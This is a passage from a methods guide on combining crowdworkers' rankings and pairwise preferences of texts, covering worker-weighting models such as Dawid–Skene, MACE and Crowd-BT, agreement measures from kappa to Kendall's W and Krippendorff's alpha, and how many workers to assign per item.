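So far, every worker has had equal weight. If the researcher knew how accurate each worker was, the best weight for that worker's choice between two texts would be ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)), assuming workers make mistakes independently. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one worker with 90% accuracy outvotes five with 60% accuracy.

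The researcher usually doesn't know how accurate each worker is, because measuring that requires knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates both. It uses the workers' responses and estimated accuracies to estimate the right answers, then uses those answers to update the accuracies, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Each worker's accuracy is recorded in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer when a particular answer is true.

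In a simplified example, three workers, X, Y and Z, compare ten pairs of texts. They all agree on two pairs. X is outvoted on one pair, Y on two and Z on five. If the majority answer counts as correct, X is right 90% of the time, Y 80% and Z 50%, which gives weights of 2.2, 1.4 and 0. The researcher then decides the pairs again with these weights. X now wins, by 2.2 to 1.4, the pair on which Y and Z had outvoted X. X therefore counts as right on all ten pairs, gets an infinite weight and decides every pair from then on.

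Ten pairs are too few to justify that much trust in any worker. Real programs reduce this overconfidence by using the probability of each answer instead of a firm decision, and often by adding small constants to their counts so that no worker is rated as perfect. They still need many judgments from each worker to distinguish skill from luck.

MACE is a method of this kind. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed it to weight workers, though some researchers use it to remove them. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013), they assume that on each item a worker either gives the correct answer or answers without looking, following a personal habit such as always choosing the first option. Hovy and colleagues admit that workers who try can still be wrong, but they wanted a simple model. The assumption fits preferences especially poorly, because two people can both try and still disagree.

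Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to rankings in the Crowd-BT model. Each worker has a probability η (eta) of agreeing with the true preference. The probability that the worker picks A over B is η × a/(a + b) + (1 − η) × b/(a + b), where a and b are the strengths of A and B. A worker with η = 1 follows Bradley–Terry exactly, while one with η = 0.5 picks at random and has no effect on the result. The computer alternates between fitting the strengths with the workers' values fixed and fitting the workers' values with the strengths fixed.

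If η is close to 0, the model reverses the worker's choices. Someone who repeatedly answered 4-3-2-1, like Worker 4, would count as another vote for A-B-C-D. Reversing the choices is appropriate if the worker misread the scale, but not if they have different taste. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant that multiplies the gap between two texts' scores by a separate number for each worker. A moderately careful worker then makes mistakes mostly on close pairs, whereas in Crowd-BT a worker with η = 0.9 gets even the most obvious pairs wrong 10% of the time.

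### When most workers share an error

All of these methods assume that the majority is roughly right. For Crowd-BT, this follows from the formula. If the researcher reverses the whole order of the texts and replaces every η with 1 − η, every observed choice keeps the same probability. The researcher therefore can't tell from the data whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong, and the result depends on the model's starting values. Chen and colleagues recommend starting every worker at η = 1.

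The test used simulated workers who made 4,000 comparisons among 100 objects. The table shows the share of all pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average worker accuracy | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone at first | Crowd-BT, after a check on five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
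| 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.17 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

Weighting workers helped a little when most of them were good. It helped a great deal when their average accuracy was 0.5, because some of the simulated workers were good and the model identified them. When most workers were wrong more often than right, weighting made a bad result worse, until the researchers started the estimation from each worker's score on five pairs with known answers.

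Few real crowds would get two-thirds of all pairs wrong, but many workers can share a habit that leads them to the wrong choice on some pairs. Suppose three of five workers always choose the longer text. They agree with one another every time, so the method rates them as accurate and the two careful readers as inaccurate. On pairs where the longer text is worse, an unweighted average would still show a 40% minority, but weighting can hide it. Workers who copy the same chatbot would also get too much weight.

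Known pairs help only if they expose the habit, for example by including a long answer that is clearly wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers without expert answers could treat a pair as known if more than ten workers judged it and at least 90% agreed. This method can identify workers who click at random, but if nearly everyone makes the same error, it would treat that error as the correct answer.

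### Do the complicated methods do better?

Mao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for rankings of four options. MTurk workers ranked pictures by the number of dots, or sliding puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. The researchers collected about 3,200 rankings for each task, then repeatedly combined samples of ten workers' rankings and compared the result with the true order.

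For recovering the full ranking, the Borda count, Kemeny's rule and the Thurstone model did about equally well, and counting only first places did noticeably worse. But for finding the best option, the Borda count was consistently among the worst methods, and counting first places did much better than simulations had predicted. One possible reason is that when a careless worker ranks the best text last, that text loses three points under Borda but only one vote when first places are counted. If the aim is to pick a single winner, first places are worth checking as well as mean ranks.

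These tasks had correct answers, unlike most rankings of text, and the differences were small enough for details to matter. *Social Choice for Human Computation* (Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2012) had reported that more complex voting rules clearly beat simple ones. The 2013 paper replaced that version and corrected an error in its tie-breaking for Kemeny's rule.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also found little difference in accuracy between the Borda count, Bradley–Terry and Rank Centrality in simulated tournaments with 50 competitors. The quality of the comparisons mattered far more than the choice of method. The test couldn't show any benefit from weighting workers, because none of the three methods weights them.

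Chen and colleagues tested weighting on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 CrowdFlower workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. They checked the resulting order of 491 documents against known reading levels. At the setting where both methods did best, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order and plain Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model gave 66.9%, presumably because this discarded the margin of each vote. The gain from weighting was small, but each worker had made only about 20 comparisons, and the workers were fairly good to begin with.

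*Rank Aggregation in Crowdsourcing for Listwise Annotations* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain on real data. For each of 600 machine-written paragraphs, ten workers put the five sentences into the most sensible order. The paper's own method, LAC, placed 79.3% of sentences in the position that experts had given them, compared with 68.9% for Bradley–Terry and 64.5% for a method based on majority votes. The paper doesn't report results for the mean rank, but with nearly complete rankings it should give about the same result as Bradley–Terry.

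LAC estimates a confusion matrix for each worker and another for each paragraph's difficulty. CrowdAgg, another method in the test, also weights workers but handled each paragraph separately, and it reached only 70.0%. Much of LAC's advantage therefore probably comes from combining evidence about each worker across paragraphs. Each worker had ranked about 239 paragraphs, which provided plenty of evidence. There was also a lot of poor work to correct. Workers spent an average of 24 seconds on paragraphs of about 300 words, so many were probably skimming.

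For ordinary labels, the gains are usually smaller. Hovy and colleagues compared MACE with majority voting on three MTurk datasets with expert answers. MACE was right on 93% of items in one dataset and 94% in another, compared with 90% and 93% for majority voting, and both methods scored 99% in the third. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that existing weighting methods beat simple ones only with three or fewer judgments per item or with unreliable workers. With five or more judgments per item from mostly good workers, majority voting did very well and outperformed most of the models.

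The mean rank is a sensible choice for a study with full rankings, five careful workers per item and no reason to suspect widespread cheating. It is easy to explain, and readers can check it by hand. A researcher who weights workers differently should also publish the unweighted result. If the two results differ, readers need to know which workers' judgments counted for less.

### Ties and missing rankings

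Workers sometimes can't separate two texts, or don't see all of them. The methods deal with this differently.

| Method | Tied texts | Texts a worker didn't rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | Share the average of their positions | Can distort the result |
| Win rate | Half a win each | Only the pairs that the worker ranked count |
| Kemeny's rule | Usually add nothing, or a fixed penalty whichever text goes first | Only the pairs that the worker ranked count |
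| Bradley–Terry | Half a win each, or an extended model | No problem if the comparisons connect all the texts |
| Plackett–Luce | Needs an extended model | Each choice is among the texts that the worker saw |
| Crowd-BT | No place in the formula | As for Bradley–Terry, but each worker needs enough judgments |
| MACE | Can be a separate answer | The model allows skipped items |

When a researcher averages ranks, two texts that tie for second and third place should get 2.5 each. If the researcher gives both a 2, as in a sports table, texts that tie often will look better than they are.

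Missing texts cause more trouble, because a text's position depends on which other texts the worker saw. Suppose three more workers join the first three in the four-text example, but see only C and D, and all rank C first. C's mean rank improves from 2.67 to (8 + 3)/6 = 1.83, and C overtakes B, although none of the new workers saw B. Kemeny's rule and the two strength models avoid this mistake. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) recommends Kemeny's rule for incomplete rankings for much the same reason.

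Texts can also tie in the final ranking, and software may then list them alphabetically or in the order of the data file. Reporting the tie is better, since otherwise a system can rank first just because of its name.

### What an average discards

Two texts can have the same mean rank even if workers disagree much more about one than the other. If four workers rank one text 1, 1, 4 and 4 and another 2, 2, 3 and 3, both have a mean of 2.5, but half of the workers put the first text at the top and half put it at the bottom, while all of them put the second in the middle. A company that wants one safe answer for everyone might choose the second text, while a company that can offer different users different answers might prefer the first.

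The mean also treats every step as equal, though the gap between first and second place may be much smaller than the gap between second and third. Bradley–Terry can estimate some of these differences from how often workers disagree, since they rarely disagree about obvious ones. But if all the workers agree, the rankings contain no information about the size of the gap, and the researcher would need scores as well.

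Researchers should keep every individual ranking, along with an anonymous code for each worker, because nobody can recover the rankings from a mean rank.

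## Which agreement measure suits rankings, and what does its value mean?

In the four-text example, the combined order stayed A, B, C, D when Worker 4 joined with a very different ranking, but the mean correlation between pairs of workers' rankings fell from 0.67 to −0.10. For complete rankings, most common measures contain much the same information. But their values for chance-level agreement differ, so 0.5 can mean decent agreement on one measure and no more than chance on another.

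### Percent agreement and kappa for pairs

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which two workers prefer the same text. Workers 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs in the example, Workers 1 and 3 on five, and Workers 2 and 3 on four. Together they agree in 14 of 18 comparisons, or 78%.

Two people who click at random still agree on half of all pairs. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides the rest by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

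κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. If two workers agree on 73% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

Even fairly accurate workers can agree on only 73% of pairs. Suppose one text in each pair really is better, and each worker independently picks it with probability p, which is above one half. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p ≈ 0.84.

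The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. Agreement would also be 73% if all workers got the same 46% of pairs right and guessed at random on the other 54%. Each worker would then be right only 73% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is for two workers and estimates chance agreement from how often each gives each answer. Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups. For each pair of texts, it uses the share of worker pairs that agree, which is 1/3 when three workers split two to one. The first three workers split on A–B and B–C and were unanimous on the other four text pairs, so observed agreement is (4 × 1 + 2 × 1/3)/6 = 0.78, as before.

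Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older measure, rather than Cohen's kappa (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). Scott's pi pools everyone's answers to estimate chance agreement, but its value is often close to that of Cohen's kappa. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information and agree on 70, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.348 and a Scott's pi of 0.341.

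### When one answer is much more common

Chance agreement rises when people give one answer most of the time. Artstein and Poesio describe a case where 95% of utterances are statements. Two people who label utterances at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

With preferences, the skew can come from how the researcher records the choices. Suppose the researcher codes each of the 18 pairwise choices made by the first three workers as "earlier letter" or "later letter". Sixteen are for the earlier letter, so chance agreement is (16/18)² + (2/18)² = 0.8025. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.7778 − 0.8025)/(1 − 0.8025) = −0.125, so the workers appear to agree less than expected by chance.

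If the researcher instead lists the two texts of each pair in random order, both codes will be about equally common and chance agreement will be close to 50%. Kappa is then about (0.78 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.56, even though the workers' choices are the same. The negative value means only that the workers don't agree on which pairs are exceptions to the alphabetical order. A researcher who wants to know whether they prefer the same texts should use the random listing. The listing must be the same for every worker, even if each saw the texts in a different order on screen.

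*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes Gwet's AC1 as a more stable alternative for skewed answers. For the alphabetical coding, AC1 is 0.72, which is higher than 0.56 because its formula is based on the assumption that chance agreement is low when answers are skewed. AC1 therefore avoids the negative value, but its assumption is debatable too.

Percent agreement alone can greatly overstate how well raters agree. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compares human ratings with those of several language models. The two best models matched the human ratings 79% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34–0.44. These figures imply that chance agreement for those two models was between 62% and 68%.

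No single number measures agreement satisfactorily when an answer is very rare. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), in which experts judged computer-generated counselling conversations, reports the percentage of sessions with consensus on safety because unsafe sessions were rare. But if nearly all sessions are safe, consensus will be high even if the experts never flag the same one. Reporting how many sessions each expert flagged and how many of those they had in common would be more informative.

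### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations for two rankings

Spearman's correlation, ρ (rho), compares the positions two workers give each text. If d is the difference between a text's two positions and n is the number of texts, then ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Workers 2 and 3 differ by 1 on A, 2 on B, 1 on C and 0 on D. The squares add to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

Kendall's correlation, written τ (tau), counts pairs instead. It is the number of pairs that two workers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Workers 2 and 3 agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Without ties, τ equals kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%.

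Both correlations run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average 0 for random rankings. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that Spearman's correlation penalises large differences in position more heavily. For example, B-A-D-C and C-A-B-D each reverse two pairs from A-B-C-D, so τ is 0.33 for both. But ρ is 0.6 for B-A-D-C, where every text moves one place, and 0.4 for C-A-B-D, where C moves two places.

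Kendall's correlation suits a study that will use the rankings as pairwise preferences, for instance to train a reward function. Spearman's ρ is better suited to a study that will use mean ranks. Neither is precise for a single item. With four texts and no ties, ρ can take only 11 different values, so researchers should average it over many items.

### Kendall's W for several rankings

Kendall's W measures how spread out the texts' rank totals are. When all workers agree, the best text collects only first places and the worst only last places, so the totals are far apart. The totals are similar when the workers' rankings cancel out.

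For m workers and n texts, W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between the texts' rank totals and the average total. The first three workers give A, B, C and D totals of 4, 6, 8 and 12. The average is 7.5, so S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35 and W = 12 × 35/(9 × 60) = 0.78. Adding Worker 4 changes the totals to 8, 9, 10 and 13, so S = 14 and W = 12 × 14/(16 × 60) = 0.175.

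W runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings from m workers give 1/m on average, because the items' rank totals differ by chance. This chance value is 0.5 for two workers, 0.33 for three and 0.2 for five. Researchers often treat 0 as the value for no agreement, but 0.33 from three workers is no evidence of agreement either, and the 0.175 from four workers is below the chance value of 0.25.

The simplest remedy is to convert W to the mean Spearman correlation between all pairs of workers, which is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). For the first three workers this gives (3 × 0.78 − 1)/2 = 0.67, and for all four it gives (4 × 0.175 − 1)/3 = −0.10. The conversion also helps in comparing studies with different numbers of workers, because a W of 0.6 corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.2 with two workers, 0.4 with three and 0.5 with five.

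*A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026) reports a W of 0.61 for five people's ratings and calls it "moderate to substantial". It also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.49, which measures agreement on scores, and calls that moderate. The two figures describe nearly the same level of agreement, since the W converts to a mean correlation of (5 × 0.61 − 1)/4 = 0.51. W looks better only because, with five raters, a mean correlation of 0 corresponds to a W of 0.2.

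A high W on a single item can also be due to chance. Once Worker 1 has ranked the four texts, the other two workers can rank them in 24 × 24 = 576 ways. In 31 of these, W is 0.78 or higher. Three people ranking at random would therefore agree at least as closely as the first three workers about 5% of the time. An average W of 0.78 across a hundred items would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

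For larger studies, a researcher can shuffle each worker's ranking many times and see what values W takes. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) uses this test. Five people compared replies that argue against a claim, but no two people judged the same pair, which ruled out kappa. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's 170 choices, ranked the replies that all five had seen, and compared the rankings. In eight of nine conditions, W was significantly higher than in 500 shuffles.

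That is good evidence of some agreement, but even weak agreement can pass the test. With five people and about 90 replies, a W of roughly 0.25 would be higher than the W from the large majority of shuffles, yet it corresponds to a mean correlation of only 0.06. The researchers point out that the true agreement was probably higher than the measured W, because each person saw each reply only two or three times and the fitted rankings were noisy.

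### Krippendorff's alpha for rankings and missing judgments

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance). *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of people, several kinds of data, and missing judgments.

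The researcher has to choose how much each disagreement counts. For unordered labels, any two different answers count as equally far apart. For ordered answers, the ordinal version treats a disagreement between first and fourth place as more serious than one between first and second. When everyone ranks every text, this amounts to squaring the difference between the two ranks.

In the example, the average squared difference between two ranks that the first three workers gave the same text is 10/12 = 0.83. The average across all pairs of the twelve ranks in the table, regardless of text, is 2.73. So α = 1 − 0.83/2.73 = 0.69. Alpha is slightly higher than the mean Spearman correlation because it includes a correction for small samples. With many items, the two are almost identical. *Graph2Counsel* uses ordinal alpha on ranks and reports about 0.70 for most of the qualities that experts ranked.

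| Measure | Data it suits | First three workers | All four workers | Value for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Pairs | 78% | 44% | 50% |
| Kappa, with chance at 50% | Pairs | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Mean Kendall correlation | Complete rankings | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Mean Spearman correlation | Complete rankings | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Kendall's W | Complete rankings | 0.78 | 0.175 | 0.33 for three workers, 0.25 for four |
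| Ordinal alpha on ranks | Complete rankings of a varying number of workers | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0 |

Alpha allows for missing judgments, but this doesn't help if workers rank different sets of texts, because first place out of two isn't equivalent to first place out of four. Suppose again that three more workers see only C and D and all put C first. They agree completely with the first three workers about these two texts. But C now has ranks of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and D has ranks of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2, so ordinal alpha drops from 0.69 to 0.19.

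Splitting the rankings into pairs avoids the problem, because all six workers who compared C with D preferred C. The researcher can then calculate alpha for unordered labels, listing the texts of each pair in random order, as with kappa.

### Ties

Ties lower the highest value the basic formula for W can reach. Suppose three workers all put A first, B and C in a tie, and D last. Their rankings are identical, but because B and C each get rank 2.5, S is 40.5 and W is 12 × 40.5/540 = 0.9. The corrected formula subtracts m × ΣT from the denominator, where T is t³ − t for each group of t tied texts. Here each worker has one tie of two texts, so T is 6, ΣT is 18 and W becomes 486/(540 − 3 × 18) = 1. Statistical software usually offers this correction, along with tau-b, a version of Kendall's correlation that also allows for ties.

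In pairwise tasks, adding a tie button changes how often workers agree by chance. If workers use all three answers equally often, they agree by chance on a third of pairs, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.59, instead of the 0.46 it gives when chance agreement is 50%. If they hardly ever press the button, chance agreement stays near 50%. Treating "A", "tie" and "B" as ordered also makes sense, so that a tie against A counts as a smaller disagreement than B against A. Ordinal alpha does this, as does weighted kappa for two workers.

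### Agreement on scores and agreement on order

For scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the texts:

ICC = (variance between texts)/(variance between texts + variance among scores for the same text)

In Lin and colleagues' study of computer-generated sounds, alpha and the ICC for a single worker's score were both about 0.32. Roughly a third of the variation in scores therefore came from differences between the sounds, and the rest from differences between workers and from inconsistency.

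James lists six versions of the ICC, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose one worker gives three texts scores of 5, 4 and 3, and a harsher worker gives them 3, 2 and 1. ICC(1,1), which is for texts scored by different random workers, is 0. ICC(2,1), which separates out harshness but counts it as disagreement, is 0.33. ICC(3,1), which leaves harshness out, is 1. Crowd studies usually need ICC(1,1), since different people score different texts. Alpha for numerical scores is also 0 here, even though the workers rank the texts in the same order.

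The opposite can happen too. Suppose two workers score four answers to an easy question and four to a hard one.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Worker X | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| Worker Y | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

Whenever X scores one answer to a question above another, Y scores it below. But both give the easy question's answers higher scores than the hard question's, so alpha is 0.81 if the scores count as numbers and 0.63 if they count as ordered grades. Their agreement about which question got better answers is irrelevant to comparing the systems that wrote them.

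The same problem may affect the alphas that Liu and colleagues report for scores. They calculated each alpha over a whole dataset, so some of the measured agreement may come from some documents having better summaries than others. The mean Spearman correlation between workers' rankings of the same document's summaries, averaged over documents, would measure agreement on the judgments behind the study's main result.

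Agreement within the same study can look very different for scores and rankings. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.10–0.36 for scores of machine-written explanations, but a W of 0.64–0.79 for rankings of the methods that wrote them. The researchers suggest that people used the scale differently but consistently. This is probably part of the explanation, but alpha was still only 0.23–0.37 after they normalised the scores. W is also higher than alpha when people agree only by chance. A W of 0.64 would mean a correlation of 0.28 between two people, or a mean correlation of 0.55 among five.

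Agreement about individual texts also differs from agreement about systems. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) uses alpha for individual summaries. For the system ranking, it uses split-half reliability, which is the correlation between the results from two independent groups of judgments. Workers can disagree about most individual summaries and still produce a stable system ranking, because random errors average out over many documents. Researchers should say which kind of agreement they measured.

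### Close texts lower every measure

Every worker in the first group ranked D last. Without D, their rankings of A, B and C have a W of 0.44 and a mean Spearman correlation of 0.17, down from 0.78 and 0.67. Both values fall because most of the workers' agreement was about D, which was obviously worse than the other texts, and not because the workers were less careful.

A low agreement value can therefore mean that the texts are similar, and a researcher can raise the value by adding a very poor system to the comparison. Agreement will also tend to fall as systems improve and their outputs become harder to tell apart. This makes it risky to compare agreement between studies that used different texts, even when they used the same measure.

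Calculating agreement separately for neighbouring and distant texts in the combined order is a useful check. In the example, the first three workers agree on 100% of comparisons between texts two or three places apart, but their average agreement on neighbouring texts is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/3 = 56%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same rankings determined which texts were neighbours. A larger study could use some workers to set the order and others to measure agreement.

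### Confidence intervals

A single agreement figure can look much more precise than it is. If two workers agree on 73 of 100 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for percent agreement is about 64% to 82%. With chance agreement at 50%, the corresponding interval for kappa is 0.29 to 0.63. With 1,000 pairs, it narrows to about 0.40 to 0.52.

Pairs from the same ranking aren't independent, so this calculation is too optimistic when six pairs come from one item. Bootstrapping handles this better. The researcher randomly draws as many items as the original study had, with replacement, and recalculates the measure. After repeating this a few thousand times, the researcher takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. It is important to draw whole items, with all their rankings, instead of single pairs.

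Even this interval describes only what might happen with other texts and the same workers, not with new workers. Karpinska and colleagues, for example, saw agreement fall to chance when they repeated their story experiment with new workers on another day. Bootstrapping the first day's stories would not have reliably covered that possibility. A small repeat with new workers is more informative, though it costs more.

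Some researchers report only that agreement was significantly better than chance. Artstein and Poesio quote Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, as calling this trivial because we usually expect much more from a reliable measurement.

### Where the cut-offs came from

The best-known labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. They called agreement slight for values up to 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8, and almost perfect above that. They admitted the divisions were arbitrary. The labels became popular in medical research, and researchers now apply them to many other measures.

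The stricter cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, in which people sort texts such as newspaper articles into categories. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8. Carletta brought the rule to computational linguistics in 1996, treating values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions.

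Krippendorff was cautious about the lower figure from the start. By 2004, according to Artstein and Poesio, he considered 0.8 the minimum for any serious purpose and called even that "a pretty low standard". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), however, describes a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable. A kappa of 0.62 can therefore be called substantial, acceptable or too low even for tentative conclusions, depending on which convention a researcher cites.

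For rankings, the choice of measure can also determine whether a study passes an agreement threshold. The first three workers have a W of 0.78, an alpha of 0.69, a mean Spearman correlation of 0.67 and a mean Kendall correlation of 0.56. A researcher who requires at least 0.667 could report that the same rankings pass easily with W or clearly fail with Kendall's correlation.

A more serious objection is that a cut-off treats all disagreement alike. Reidsma and Carletta tested this by simulating 3,000 examples with known labels, adding errors, and training a neural network on 2,000 of them. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the flawed and the true labels. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore many of them, even at low values of kappa, and did better on the true labels than on the flawed ones.

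When the simulated workers overused one label instead, the network learned to overuse it too. The network then scored better on the flawed labels than on the true ones, so a researcher without the true labels would have overestimated its performance. If the label was only weakly related to the data, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. The simulation used five labels rather than preferences, but workers who all favor long answers make the same kind of error, and their data can pass every conventional cut-off for agreement.

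Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only agreement values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose and don't think journals should require one. They recommend reporting how many people judged the data and whether they worked independently, and including a table of their answers. For rankings, the closest equivalent is a table of win rates for every pair of texts or systems, along with the mean correlation within items, its confidence interval and the number of workers.

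The meaning of an agreement figure also depends on whether it describes one worker or an average of several. Lin and colleagues averaged five workers' scores for each sound. The reliability of that average was about 0.70, which they call moderate to good under standard guidelines, compared with 0.32 for a single worker. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether Landis and Koch's labels should apply to averages.

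## How many workers should judge each item?

Three workers per item is the most common choice. Karpinska and colleagues found that 16 of the 45 papers in their survey used three, while 14 gave no number and the others ranged from two to eleven. Three workers are fairly cheap and can't tie on a choice between two texts, but their combined judgment of a single item is often still unreliable. Three may be too many for finding out which of two systems is better, because the same money usually achieves more when each worker judges a different item.

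The custom of collecting several ratings per item is almost as old as MTurk. Wong and Paritosh cite *Cheap and Fast But Is It Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) as early evidence that averages of several ratings match expert judgments better than single ratings do. That doesn't show that three workers is the right number, and in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) argue that the one to five people most researchers use are often too few.

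### What an average of three is worth

Averaging the scores of k workers leaves the real differences between the texts as they are and divides the random part of the variance by k. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, gives the reliability of the average:

reliability with k workers = k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

The intraclass correlation, r, measures the reliability of a single worker's scores. If r is 0.2, the average of three workers' scores has a reliability of 0.6/1.4 = 0.43.

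| Workers | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Each extra worker adds less reliability than the one before. When the reliability of a single worker's judgments, r, is 0.2, going from one worker to three raises the reliability of the averaged judgments by 0.23, while going from ten to sixteen raises it by only 0.09.

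Rearranging the formula gives k = R(1 − r)/(r(1 − R)), the group size needed for a target reliability R. For the computer-generated sounds that Lin and colleagues studied, r was 0.32, so their five workers reached 0.70 and they would have needed nine to reach 0.8. If r is only 0.1, which is close to many of the alphas in Karpinska and colleagues' story experiments, reaching 0.8 takes 36 workers. In translation research, Graham, Baldwin and Mathur concluded in 2015 that a score for a single translation needed at least 15 ratings, according to *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024).

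For complete rankings, r can be the mean Spearman correlation between workers, averaged over the items. If that correlation is 0.67, as in the four-text example, the mean ranks of three workers have a reliability of 0.86.

Wong and Paritosh tested the effect of averaging on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs for checking whether a program can tell how similar two words are. In the original, 13 people rated every pair, and researchers using the set rely only on the averages. Wong and Paritosh collected 13 new ratings per pair on MTurk, then repeated the collection with the same pairs. They compared single ratings from the two collections, then averages of two ratings, and so on up to 13. Krippendorff's alpha between the collections was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13.

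From 0.574, the formula predicts 0.946 for 13 workers, which is very close to the measured value. When Wong and Paritosh gave the formula only two ratings per pair, its predictions still followed the measured values well. A pilot with two workers per item can therefore show roughly how reliable a larger group would be, as long as the pilot has enough items.

They call the reliability of the combined judgment k-rater reliability, and argue that researchers should report it along with the single-worker figure. The single-worker figure describes the labelling process, while the k-rater figure describes the data that people use. Readers who saw only the 0.574 would think the WordSim averages were much less reliable than they are. If only the 0.940 were reported, readers couldn't tell how much individual workers disagreed, and a researcher with vague instructions could get a respectable figure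 just by hiring more people.

### Majority votes on pairs

The Spearman–Brown formula applies to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, but the calculation is easy if each pair has a better text and every worker independently picks it with the same probability.

If each worker has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, three workers are all right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. The majority of three is therefore right 78% of the time. With five workers, the majority is right 84% of the time. Adding a fourth worker to three doesn't improve accuracy, because four workers who settle ties by tossing a coin are right exactly as often as three.

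A majority vote improves accuracy much less when the texts are close in quality. If each worker is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right only 57% of the time, and it would take about 60 such workers to match three who are each right 70% of the time. If workers are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the result worse. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues prove in *Minority Reports* (2025) that adding two votes to an odd-sized group lowers the chance of a wrong majority only if the typical worker is right more than half the time.

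All these figures depend on workers making their mistakes independently. Suppose workers are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only 30% of the time on the rest, because there the worse text is longer and workers share a liking for long texts. The average worker is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of three is now right on 76% of pairs and a majority of five on 79%. Even very large groups stay at about 80%, because they are almost certain to choose wrongly on the remaining fifth. Workers who consult the same chatbot also share mistakes, with the same effect.

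The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't detect shared bias either. It treats workers' shared preference for long texts as a real difference between the texts, so the predicted reliability still approaches 1 as more workers are added.

### More workers or more items?

Many studies only need to know which system is better on average, so they can do without a reliable judgment of every item.

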